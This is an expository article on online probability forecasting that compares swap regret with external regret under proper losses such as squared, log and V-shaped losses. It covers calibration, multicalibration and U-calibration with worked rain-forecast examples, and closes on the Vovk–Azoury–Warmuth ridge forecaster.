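# Swap regret versus external regret for online forecasters under proper losses

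## The forecasting game, proper losses and the two regrets

In online forecasting, a forecaster gives probabilities for a sequence of yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain each day, and learns each outcome before forecasting the next. Online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies this task, assumes nothing about where the events come from, so tomorrow's weather need not resemble last month's. That leaves no "true" probability to compare a forecast with. Forecasters are instead judged in hindsight by their *regret*, which is the forecaster's total loss after $T$ rounds minus the total loss that some simple alternative would have had on the same rounds. The number of rounds $T$ is called the *horizon*.

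*External regret* compares the forecaster's loss with that of the best single rule from a fixed class, applied on every round. *Swap regret* allows a different rule for each value the forecaster announced, such as one for the rounds where it announced 30% and another for the rounds where it announced 70%. Low swap regret is harder to achieve. For squared loss against linear functions of $d$ features, external regret is of order $d \log T$ and swap regret is of order $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

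### One round of the game

Each round $t$ has four steps, which follow the protocol that Okoroafor (2026) sets out in *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses*:

1. The forecaster sees the *context* $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers called *features* (for rain: humidity, pressure, wind direction and so on).
2. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution over a *grid*, the finite set of values it may announce. A typical grid is $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$.
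3. The forecaster draws a value $p_t$ from that distribution. This is its forecast.
4. The outcome $y_t$ appears, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and the forecaster pays a loss $\ell(p_t, y_t)$.

Forecasts come from a grid because swap regret groups the rounds by announced value. The rounds with the same announced value form a *bucket*. If the forecaster never repeated a value, each of the $T$ rounds would be its own bucket. A comparison that may treat each bucket separately could then fit every outcome perfectly, and the forecaster would have no hope of matching it.

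Contexts and outcomes may be *adversarial*, meaning that an opponent picks them round by round to make the forecaster perform badly. This assumption is useful because a guarantee against such an opponent holds for every sequence. In Okoroafor's version, the opponent knows the whole past and the distribution from step 2, but the outcome cannot depend on the fresh draw in step 3. In *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023), the opponent commits earlier, fixing the features and the chance of $y_t = 1$ at the start of the round from the history alone.

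The forecaster must hide its random draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who controls the event and sees the forecast first. The agent can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that the announced probabilities miss the observed frequencies by at least 50 percentage points forever. A forecaster that never randomises has the same problem, since anyone who knows its method knows its forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature always has a sequence on which a forecaster that doesn't randomise does poorly, but a forecaster that randomises can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies.

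### Proper losses

A loss function ought not to reward a forecaster for announcing something other than what it believes. Suppose the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster announces $q$. Its expected loss is

$$L_p(q) = (1-p)\,\ell(q,0) + p\,\ell(q,1).$$

The loss is *proper* if, for every $p$, announcing $q = p$ minimizes the expected loss when the outcome is drawn from $p$. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart use the older name, proper scoring rules, and describe them as the rules for which the best forecast is the true distribution.

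*Squared loss*, $\ell(p,y) = (p-y)^2$, also called the Brier score, is proper. The check takes two lines:

$$L_p(q) = (1-p)\,q^2 + p\,(1-q)^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$

$$\phantom{L_p(q)} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero at $q = p$. The first term is also the exact amount that a wrong forecast adds to the expected loss. For example, announcing 0.5 for an event of probability 0.3 adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

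The absolute error $|q - y|$ looks like a reasonable loss but is not proper. If the forecaster believes the outcome has probability $p$ and announces $q$, the expected loss is $(1-p)q + p(1-q) = p + q(1-2p)$. For any $p$ below one half, this is smallest at $q = 0$, so a forecaster who believes there is a 40% chance of rain does best by announcing 0%.

*Log loss* is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not. Here the extra cost of announcing $q$ when the truth is $p$ works out as

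$$L_p(q) - L_p(p) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, never negative and zero only at $q = p$. So log loss is proper too. Unlike squared loss it has no upper limit: a forecaster that announces 0% and then sees rain pays an infinite loss.

A *V-shaped loss* comes from a decision with a threshold $v$. Think of someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least $v$. Write

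$$\ell_v(p,y) = (v-y)\,\mathrm{sgn}(p-v),$$

where the sign is $+1$ for $p \ge v$ and $-1$ otherwise. With $v = 0.3$, carrying the umbrella on a dry day costs 0.3 and carrying it on a wet day gains 0.7; leaving it at home has the opposite payoffs. If the chance of rain is really 0.5, any forecast from 0.3 up has expected loss $-0.2$ and any forecast below 0.3 has expected loss $+0.2$. The true probability always falls on the right side of the threshold, so the loss is proper, though only just: forecasts of 0.31 and 0.99 fare identically. The name comes from the lowest expected loss, $-|p-v|$, whose graph turned upside down is a V with its corner at $v$. These losses look artificial, but they matter because, as Okoroafor uses, every bounded proper loss is a mixture of V-shaped ones with positive weights, up to terms that cancel in comparisons.

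(The word "proper" has a second, unrelated use in learning theory. *Proper learning* means that the learner must output a member of the class of rules it competes with. No such restriction applies here. A forecaster judged against linear functions may compute its forecasts in any way it likes, and a proper loss is a property of the scoring, not of the forecaster.)

### The two regrets against constant forecasts

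Start without features, so that the only alternatives are constant forecasts. External regret is

$$\mathrm{ExtReg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(p_t,y_t) \;-\; \min_{q \in [0,1]} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(q,y_t).$$

For a proper loss, the best constant forecast $q$ in hindsight is the overall frequency of the event. If the event happened on a fraction $\bar y$ of the rounds, the second sum is $T \cdot L_{\bar y}(q)$, which is minimized at $q = \bar y$ because the loss is proper.

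Swap regret applies the same comparison inside each bucket and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T = \sum_{v \in \text{grid}} \left[\, \sum_{t:\,p_t=v} \ell(v,y_t) \;-\; \min_{q_v \in [0,1]} \sum_{t:\,p_t=v} \ell(q_v,y_t) \right].$$

By the same argument the best $q_v$ is the frequency within bucket $v$, which is where the link between swap regret and calibration comes from. Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, write the same idea as a maximum over all functions $\phi$ that turn the announced value into another one. They call it *full* swap regret to stress that $\phi$ may be any function at all, not just, say, a linear one. (They compute it from the probabilities of step 2, giving what is called pseudo swap regret, where the formula above uses the forecasts actually drawn.)

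External regret can be negative while swap regret is positive. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.4 on 50 days, and it rains on 10 of them. On another 50 days it announces 0.6, and it rains on 40. Its squared loss is 10 on each set of days, or 20 in total. The best constant forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 25, so the external regret is $-5$. But the forecasts were too close to 0.5. Replacing every 0.4 with 0.2 and every 0.6 with 0.8 reduces the loss to 16, so the swap regret is $+4$.

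The two regrets also differ in whether the forecaster has to randomise. Under squared loss, a forecaster can keep external regret low without randomising because, as Garg and colleagues point out, replacing a random forecast with its average never increases the expected squared loss. The average may fall between grid points, so the forecaster must be free to announce any number. Keeping swap regret low does require randomising. Against a deterministic forecaster, the opponent can choose rain whenever the forecast is below one half and sunshine otherwise, which makes the loss at least $1/4$ in every round. All rounds with the same forecast then have the same outcome, so swapping each announced value for 0 or 1 would have brought the loss to zero, and swap regret is at least $T/4$.

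### Adding features

Now let the alternatives use the context. A *comparator class* $\mathcal F$ is a set of rules $f$, each of which turns a context into a forecast. The main case is the *linear class*, the rules $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$ with bounded weights $\theta$ and bounded features; if one feature is always 1, the class includes constant forecasts. The regrets become

$$\mathrm{ExtReg}_T(\mathcal F) = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(p_t,y_t) - \min_{f \in \mathcal F} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(f(x_t),y_t),$$

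$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T(\mathcal F) = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(p_t,y_t) - \sum_{v \in \text{grid}} \; \min_{f_v \in \mathcal F} \sum_{t:\,p_t=v} \ell(f_v(x_t),y_t).$$

If an infinite class has no best rule, the minimum means the greatest lower bound. The formulas reduce to the ones without features when $\mathcal F$ is the set of constant functions.

Nothing in the second formula forbids choosing the same $f$ for every bucket. Whoever does so gets exactly the benchmark in the first formula. The freedom to choose separately can only lower the benchmark's loss, hence

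$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T(\mathcal F) \;\ge\; \mathrm{ExtReg}_T(\mathcal F),$$

on every sequence and for every loss. Any forecaster with low swap regret therefore has low external regret for free. Swap regret also cannot fall below zero if the class contains the constants, since the comparator in bucket $v$ can always imitate the forecaster by answering $v$.

Swap regret allows far more alternatives than external regret. With 3 rules and a grid of 11 values, it allows $3^{11} = 177{,}147$, while external regret allows 3. Suppose the forecaster in the rain example sees one feature $x$, equal to 1 on days with a west wind and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that among the days with forecast 0.4 it rained exactly when the wind was from the west, and among the days with forecast 0.6 exactly when it was not. Over all 100 days the wind then has no predictive value, because it rained on half of the 20 west-wind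 days and on half of the other 80. The best single rule is still to forecast 0.5, and external regret is still $-5$. But $f(x) = x$ is perfect on the days with forecast 0.4 and $f(x) = 1-x$ is perfect on the days with forecast 0.6, so swap regret is now 20, the forecaster's entire loss.

Okoroafor justifies such a flexible benchmark by how people use forecasts. A clinical risk score leads to different follow-up at low, medium and high risk, and lenders apply different underwriting policies to different bands of credit scores. Users can already treat each band by its own rule, so a benchmark that allows this measures whether they could have done better than by taking the score at face value. The benchmark's flexibility must still be limited. If the alternative could choose a fresh forecast every round, unrestricted by a class or buckets, a forecaster facing fair coin flips would incur an average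 loss of at least $1/4$ per round while the alternative would incur none.

### Where the notions come from

External regret comes from the problem of learning from expert advice, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of $N$ experts or actions and tries to do nearly as well as the best one. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, credit Hannan (1957) with the first algorithms whose external regret grows more slowly than $T$.

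The idea of swap regret comes from game theory. In a *correlated equilibrium*, an umpire draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and tells each player only its own move, and no player can gain by applying any function to the recommendation, such as "when told to play left, play right". These functions are the $\phi$ of swap regret. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that two players who forecast each other's moves with calibrated forecasts, and always play the best response to the forecast, end up near correlated equilibria. In their work on calibration, they also introduced *internal regret*, which allows only one action to be replaced by another. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, illustrate it with the complaint "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". They named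 the version that allows all actions to be replaced at once swap regret, and showed how to turn any method for low external regret into one for low swap regret.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) introduced features in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. They worked in the offline setting, where examples come from a fixed distribution and the learner outputs one predictor. In their game, the learner first chooses a predictor, and an adversary then picks the best rule in a class separately for each set of examples that share a prediction. In ordinary *agnostic learning*, the learner competes with the single best rule for the whole population, without assuming that any rule in the class is right. Garg and colleagues extended the swap definition to online forecasting for squared loss, under the name *contextual swap regret*.

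### How to read a rate

A statement such as "swap regret is of order $T^{1/3}$" describes growth, not a value. An upper bound $O(T^{1/3})$ means that some forecaster keeps its regret below a constant times $T^{1/3}$ on every sequence. A lower bound $\Omega(T^{1/3})$ means that every forecaster meets some opponent who forces regret of at least a constant times $T^{1/3}$. A tilde, as in $\tilde O(T^{1/3})$, means that the bound ignores factors that are powers of $\log T$; in words, it holds "up to logarithms". The constants can matter in practice, but over long horizons the exponent wins:

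| Horizon $T$ | $\log T$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 10 | 32 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 100 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 21 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 250,000,000 |

The last column is *linear*. The deterministic forecaster above has linear regret, since its average regret per round stays at $1/4$ or more however long it plays. The other columns are *sublinear*, which means that average regret vanishes as $T$ grows, at a speed given by the exponent. For example, a total regret of $T^{1/3}$ is an average of $T^{-2/3}$ per round, which is 0.01 after a thousand rounds and 0.0001 after a million. Some papers report the total and others the average, so $T^{1/3}$ in one paper and $T^{-2/3}$ in another can be the same rate.

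The regret rate determines how many rounds the forecaster needs before its average regret falls to some small $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, external regret of $d \log T$ requires about $d/\varepsilon$ rounds. For swap regret, solving $d^{2/3}T^{1/3} = \varepsilon T$ gives $T = d/\varepsilon^{3/2}$. With 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 1,000 rounds for external regret and 10,000 for swap regret.

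## What low swap regret guarantees that low external regret does not

Under squared loss, low swap regret guarantees that the announced probabilities match the observed frequencies, so it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Low external regret does not guarantee this, because forecasts that separate rainy days from dry ones can have low external regret even when their probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. In the setting without features, exact formulas for the two regrets show how this happens.

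### Swap regret as calibration error

Take the bucket of rounds on which the forecaster announced $p$. Let $n_p$ be the number of these rounds and $\bar y_p$ the fraction of them on which the event happened. For any number $q$,

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(q-y_t)^2 = n_p(q-\bar y_p)^2 + n_p\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p).$$

This is the calculation that showed squared loss to be proper, with the bucket's frequency in place of the true probability. The best replacement for $p$ is again $\bar y_p$, and it saves exactly $n_p(p-\bar y_p)^2$. Summing over buckets gives

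$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T = \sum_p n_p\,(p-\bar y_p)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the *l2 calibration error*, the squared gap between each bucket's announced value and its observed frequency, weighted by bucket size. So swap regret against constants under squared loss equals the l2 calibration error.

For external regret, apply the same formula to all $T$ rounds as if they were one bucket. The best constant forecast is the overall frequency $\bar y$, and its loss is $T\bar y(1-\bar y)$. This loss splits into a part within buckets and a part between them:

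$$T\,\bar y(1-\bar y) = \sum_p n_p\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p) + \sum_p n_p(\bar y_p-\bar y)^2.$$

The forecaster's own loss is its swap regret plus the same within-bucket part. Subtracting, the within-bucket parts cancel:

$$\mathrm{ExtReg}_T = \underbrace{\sum_p n_p(p-\bar y_p)^2}_{\text{swap regret}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_p n_p(\bar y_p-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

*Resolution* measures how much the frequency of the event differs between buckets. It depends only on which rounds the forecaster groups together, not on the forecasts it assigns to them. In the earlier rain example, the frequency of rain was 0.2 on the 50 days with forecast 0.4 and 0.8 on the 50 days with forecast 0.6. Swap regret is $100\times 0.2^2=4$ and resolution is $100\times 0.3^2=9$. Subtracting resolution from swap regret gives the external regret of $-5$ found before.

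Splitting the squared loss into a calibration part and a part that no relabelling can remove is an old result in the study of weather forecasts. Foster and Hart trace it to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972) and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), and prove it for every proper loss. The identity for external regret also holds for every proper loss. If $D(q,p)=L_q(p)-L_q(q)$ is the extra expected loss from announcing $p$ when the true probability is $q$, then swap regret is $\sum_p n_p D(\bar y_p,p)$, resolution is $\sum_p n_p D(\bar y_p,\bar y)$, and external regret is still swap regret minus resolution.

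### How informative forecasts hide miscalibration

Suppose half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and the forecaster announces 0.6 before every 1 and 0.4 before every 0. Each forecast is off by 0.4, so the total squared loss is $0.16T$. The best constant forecast, 0.5, has a loss of $0.25T$, so external regret is $-0.09T$. But replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would remove the whole loss, so swap regret is $0.16T$. The bucket frequencies are 1 and 0, each 0.5 away from the overall frequency, so resolution is $0.25T$. This matches the identity, since swap regret minus resolution is $0.16T-0.25T=-0.09T$.

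No forecaster could do this against an opponent who chooses outcomes unpredictably. But an overly cautious meteorologist with excellent instruments could come close by anticipating nearly all the rain and still moving every forecast towards the middle. External regret would never reveal the excess caution.

Other forecasters on the same half-and-half sequence show how far the two regrets can come apart (all entries are multiples of $T$):

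| Forecasts | Loss | Swap regret | Resolution | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 before zeros, 0.51 before ones | 0.2401 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | −0.0099 |
| 0.4 before zeros, 0.6 before ones | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0 or 1, right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| 0 before zeros, 1 before ones | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Resolution is at most $T/4$, so a forecaster with external regret of zero or less has swap regret of at most $T/4$. The forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 nearly reach that limit.

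The table also shows that forecasts can have low swap regret without being informative. Announcing 0.5 every day gives zero swap regret but a larger loss than the badly calibrated forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6. Low swap regret against constants means only that nobody could have improved the forecasts by relabelling them.

### With features, low swap regret implies multicalibration

Features close part of this gap, because the comparators can then use information that the forecaster ignored. In the wind example, swap regret was 4 against constants and 20 once the comparators could use the wind direction. The difference of 16 is the value that the wind direction adds to the forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of sum holds for every user of the forecasts. The possible gain from using the forecasts together with a second signal equals the gain from relabelling the forecasts alone plus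 the value that the signal adds to them.

*Multicalibration* is the version of calibration for this setting. It requires that within each bucket the forecast errors $y_t-p$ be uncorrelated with every function $f$ in the class. The quantity to keep small is the average

$$\rho_{p,f}=\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p} f(x_t)\,(y_t-p).$$

If $f$ is always 1, this is the ordinary calibration gap $\bar y_p-p$. If $f$ is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, a value of zero means the errors balance out among the over-65s who received the forecast $p$.

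Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction*, adapt an argument of Garg and colleagues to show that low swap regret under squared loss implies that these correlations are small. The argument requires a class that contains $af+b$ whenever it contains $f$. Linear functions meet this requirement if one feature is constant and the bound on the weights is large enough.

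Suppose that in the bucket $p$ some $f$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ has correlation $\alpha>0$ with the errors. Use it to correct the forecast, by $f'(x)=p+\eta f(x)$ for some small step $\eta$. Within the bucket $p$ is a constant, so $f'$ is a scaled and shifted copy of $f$ and belongs to the class. Expanding the squares, the average improvement per round is

$$\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\Big[(p-y_t)^2-(f'(x_t)-y_t)^2\Big]=2\eta\alpha-\eta^2\mu,$$

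where $\mu$ is the average of $f(x_t)^2$ over the bucket and is at most 1. With $\eta=\alpha$ the improvement is $2\alpha^2-\alpha^2\mu$, which is at least $\alpha^2$. If the correlation is negative, use $-f$ instead. Now do this in every bucket, with the function that has the largest correlation there. Swap regret is at least the total improvement, hence

$$\sum_p n_p\,\max_f \rho_{p,f}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{SwapReg}_T(\mathcal F).$$

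The left-hand side is the *l2 multicalibration error*, in the strong form that allows a different $f$ in each bucket. The corrected rule $f'$ can take absolute values up to 2, so the comparators on the right need twice the range of the functions on the left. Luo and colleagues use the same algebra, but they take the larger step $\eta=\min(1,\alpha/\mu)$, which gains at least as much, and weight each round by the probability of drawing $p$ instead of counting the rounds on which the forecaster drew it.

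In the wind example, let $f$ be $+1$ on west-wind days and $-1$ on other days. Among the 50 days with forecast 0.4, it rained on the 10 west-wind days and on no others, so

$$\alpha=\frac{10\times 0.6+40\times 0.4}{50}=0.44.$$

The corrected rule predicts 0.84 on west-wind days and $-0.04$ otherwise. (Negative numbers are not probabilities, but the squared loss is still defined for them.) Its average daily loss is $0.44^2=0.1936$ lower than the forecast's, which is 0.2.

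The proof also shows why low external regret does not give the same guarantee. Over the whole game, the corrected forecast would be $p_t+\eta f(x_t)$, which is usually not a function in the class because $p_t$ changes from round to round. So the correction could have helped even when external regret is low.

For small groups, swap regret is considerably stricter than l2 multicalibration. Suppose that 1% of the patients in a bucket belong to some group, and that the event is 50 percentage points more common among them than forecast. With $f$ equal to 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere, $\alpha=0.005$ and $\alpha^2=0.000025$. But correcting the forecast for only these patients improves the average squared loss in the bucket by $0.01\times 0.5^2=0.0025$, a hundred times as much. The bound $\alpha^2$ understates this improvement by a factor of $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the bucket.

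If every correlation is exactly zero, the converse also holds. For any $f$ in the class, replacing the forecast $p$ with $f(x_t)$ improves the average loss in a bucket by twice the average of $(f(x_t)-p)(y_t-p)$ minus the average of $(f(x_t)-p)^2$. The first average is zero, so no $f$ can beat the forecast. Perfect multicalibration is therefore equivalent to the absence of any profitable swap. Two groups had found this independently for data from a fixed distribution before Garg and colleagues extended it to the online setting.

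### What this means for someone who acts on the forecasts

Consider a user who chooses an action $a$ and receives a payoff $u(a,y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. The user trusts the forecast $p$ and takes the action $a(p)$ with the highest expected payoff under it. Define the user's loss as $\ell(p,y)=-u(a(p),y)$. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) notes that this loss is proper, because if the true probability is $p$, no other forecast can lead the user to a better action than $a(p)$.

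Under this loss, external regret is what the user would have gained by taking the best single action on every round. Swap regret is what the user would have gained by reading each announced value differently, for instance by treating every 0.4 as a 0.2. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the user gains nothing by rereading them. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of 20% and 80% forecasts of rain, where it rains at exactly those rates. A user who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% chooses rightly on 80% of days and could not do better by responding differently to either forecast.

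Miscalibration does not hurt every user of a forecast. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) consider forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. A user who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 0.3 does lose, because they take it on days forecast at 0.4, when the chance is only 0.2.

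Swap regret under squared loss limits the damage for all users at once. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The user's swap regret is $\sum_p n_p D(\bar y_p,p)$ for the user's own loss. Since $D$ is never negative, $D(q,p)$ is at most $D(q,p)+D(p,q)$. Writing $g(p)=\ell(p,1)-\ell(p,0)$, this sum simplifies to

$$D(q,p)+D(p,q)=(p-q)\,\big(g(q)-g(p)\big)\;\le\;2\,|p-q|,$$

because $g$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Rereading the forecasts can therefore gain the user at most twice the *l1 calibration error* $\sum_p n_p|p-\bar y_p|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the l1 error is at most $\sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{SwapReg}_T}$, with swap regret measured under squared loss. If this swap regret averages $\varepsilon$ per round, no user can gain more than $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ per round. Some user can gain at least $\varepsilon$, namely one whose payoff is $1-(a-y)^2$. Hu and Wu prove both bounds and show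 that neither can improve by more than a constant factor in general. An average swap regret of 0.0001, for example, leaves every user within 0.02 per round of the best possible use of the forecasts.

External regret under squared loss gives users no comparable protection. Kleinberg and colleagues take the forecaster in the table that always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, with external regret $-0.05T$. Their user can bet on 1, to win 0.9 or lose 0.1, or bet on 0, to win 0.1 or lose 0.9. Betting on 1 is the better choice whenever its probability is above 10%. After a forecast of 0 the event still happens 20% of the time, so the user should bet on 1 every round, for a payoff of $0.4T$. A user who trusts the forecasts earns only $0.3T$, even though the forecaster has lower squared loss than every constant forecast. The problem extends beyond squared loss. For any bounded proper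 loss, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts with negligible regret under that loss and linear regret under some other proper loss.

### Swapping forecasts and swapping decisions

Game theory usually defines swap regret over actions, as what the user would have gained by, for example, replacing every "take the umbrella" with "leave it at home". Defining it over forecasts is finer, because two forecasts that lead to the same action can have different replacements. Foster and Hart illustrate the difference with a user who cares only whether the chance of rain is above one half, and a forecast of 0.7 for days on which it rains 20% of the time.

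Suppose the forecast is 0.7 on 100 days, 20 of them rainy, and 0.9 on 300 days, 270 of them rainy. The user takes an umbrella on all 400 days and is right on 290. Leaving it at home every day would be right on only 110, so the user has no regret over actions. Leaving it at home only when the forecast is 0.7 would be right on $80+270=350$ days, so the user's regret over forecasts is 60 days.

For a given user, low regret over actions is thus a weaker condition than calibration, and uncalibrated forecasts can satisfy it. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) builds forecasts that are only required to be unbiased on a well-chosen collection of events. This can be enough because, if the forecast errors sum to zero over the rounds on which the user plays some action $a$, the user could not have gained by switching to another action $b$ on those rounds. With two outcomes,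 the payoff difference between $b$ and $a$ is a linear function of the outcome, so its total over these rounds is the same whether it is computed from the outcomes or the forecasts. That total cannot be positive, since $a$ was the best choice under every one of those forecasts. If the user plays $a$ at both 0.7 and 0.9, errors of opposite sign at those two forecasts may therefore cancel without making the user's actions worse.

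How much weaker the condition is depends on how many actions the user has. With only two actions, no user of the 0.4 and 0.6 forecasts has any regret over actions, because either both forecasts lead to the action that is best on average or each leads to the action that is right every time. A user with squared loss and the three actions 0, 0.4 and 0.6 would gain $0.08T$ by replacing 0.4 with 0. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) therefore takes the worst case over all users with a given number of actions. A user with a separate best action for every grid value never takes the same action for two different forecasts, so forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user, with any number of actions, has regret over actions.

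### Do users need this much?

Kleinberg and colleagues propose a weaker standard based on *U-calibration error*, the largest external regret against constant forecasts under any proper loss with values between $-1$ and $1$. A low error is necessary and sufficient for every user with bounded payoffs to do about as well by trusting the forecasts as by taking the best fixed action. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as "prediction as a service", in which one stream of forecasts serves many unknown users, each of whom could instead rely on a fixed base rate. When forecasts can also use features, the corresponding guarantee is *omniprediction*, under which each user does about as well as with the best rule in a class, judged by that user's own loss.

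One argument for U-calibration is that calibration error can be large even when every user does at least as well as with a calibrated forecaster. On the half-and-half sequence, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated. If each forecast is moved towards the coming outcome by a different tiny amount, no more than 0.001, every user still does at least as well, because no proper loss increases when a forecast moves towards the outcome. But all the forecasts are now different, so each round is its own bucket, and the l1 calibration error rises from zero to about $T/2$. A finite grid rules out this construction, but the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 in the table have the same effect with just two values. Another argument for U-calibration is that forecasters can reduce U-calibration error faster than l1 calibration error.

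External regret is a common standard for people who act on predictions. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) applies it to traders and inventory planners who respond to a sequence model's forecasts. The paper proves that, for any such model, a user who always takes the best response has linear external regret under some payoff function and sequence of outcomes. It also proves that adding noise to the response to a suitable model avoids this.

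Hu and Wu reply that forecasts can have zero U-calibration error and still leave users with a large avoidable loss. In their example, the forecast is 1/4 before every zero and 3/4 before every one, but 0.4 and 0.6 work just as well. To check that the 0.4 and 0.6 forecasts have zero U-calibration error, it is enough to consider users with a single threshold $v$, since every bounded proper loss is a mixture of V-shaped ones. A user with $v$ at most 0.4 always takes the umbrella, and a user with $v$ above 0.6 never does. In both cases, that is the best fixed action. For $v$ in between, the user is right every day, so no user has positive external regret at any threshold.

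The user with threshold 0.3 from the earlier umbrella example wins or loses 0.7 on a wet day and 0.3 on a dry one. This user carries an umbrella every day and earns 0.2 per day on average. Treating a forecast of 0.4 as "no rain" would raise that to 0.5, because the forecast is 0.4 on every dry day and never on a wet one. U-calibration measures only external regret, which is zero for this user, while swap regret under the user's own loss is $0.3T$.

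Whether the missing 0.3 per day counts against the forecaster depends on what the user could have done instead. Hu and Wu point out that, after enough days, a user will work out what each forecast really means. This requires the pattern to persist, and an adversary could reverse it as soon as the user catches on, leaving a gain that exists only in hindsight. That objection applies equally to external regret, because the best fixed action is also known only in hindsight. A better argument for U-calibration is that reinterpreting forecasts takes more data, since the user must estimate a frequency for each announced value instead of one overall. A user without that data can only fall back on a fixed action, and U-calibration bounds regret against the best one. Low swap regret saves users who do have the data from redoing part of the forecaster's work.

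Swap regret can also be large even when the forecasts are good. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine a source that draws a probability uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3 each day, announces it, and lets the event happen with exactly that probability. The source is perfectly calibrated. But no two forecasts are the same, so in hindsight each can be replaced by its outcome, and measured swap regret is at least $1/9$ per round no matter how many rounds there are. They propose that users round the forecasts before acting on them. They regard low swap regret as the purpose of calibrated forecasts, so they are willing to change how users respond to forecasts in order to achieve it.

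In the online game, forecasts are already rounded to a grid. Suppose a forecaster announces the true probability $p$, always a grid value, on $n_p$ independent rounds. The expected value of $n_p(p-\bar y_p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$, which is at most $1/4$ and does not grow with $n_p$. With a grid of 11 values, chance alone therefore adds less than 3 to swap regret on average over the whole game, however long it lasts.

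## External regret against linear functions under squared loss

Low external regret is a weaker guarantee than low swap regret, but it is much easier to achieve. Under squared loss, a simple forecaster keeps its external regret against linear functions of $d$ features to about $d\log T$ on every sequence, and no forecaster can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The forecaster is a small variation on ridge regression, a standard way of fitting linear functions to data.

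### The ridge forecaster

Ordinary ridge regression would forecast round $t$ by finding the weights $u$ that minimize

$$\sum_{s<t}(u\cdot x_s-y_s)^2+\lambda\|u\|^2$$

and announcing $u\cdot x_t$. The penalty $\lambda\|u\|^2$, with $\lambda>0$, keeps the weights small while there is little data. In 1997, Vovk's *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression* introduced a slightly different method. Vovk (2001), in *Competitive On-line Statistics*, and Azoury and Warmuth (2001), in *Relative Loss Bounds for On-Line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family*, developed it further, and the literature now calls it the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster.

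The forecaster stores a $d\times d$ matrix $A$, which starts with $\lambda$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a list $b$ of $d$ numbers, which starts at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. See the features $x_t$ and add $x_tx_t^\top$ to $A$. (This is the matrix whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the product of features $i$ and $j$.)
2. Announce $p_t=b^\top A^{-1}x_t$.
3. See the outcome $y_t$ and add $y_tx_t$ to $b$.

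The matrix $A$ records which combinations of features have come up and how often, and $b$ records how the features went together with the outcome. Updating $A^{-1}$ directly with a standard trick takes about $d^2$ arithmetic operations per round.

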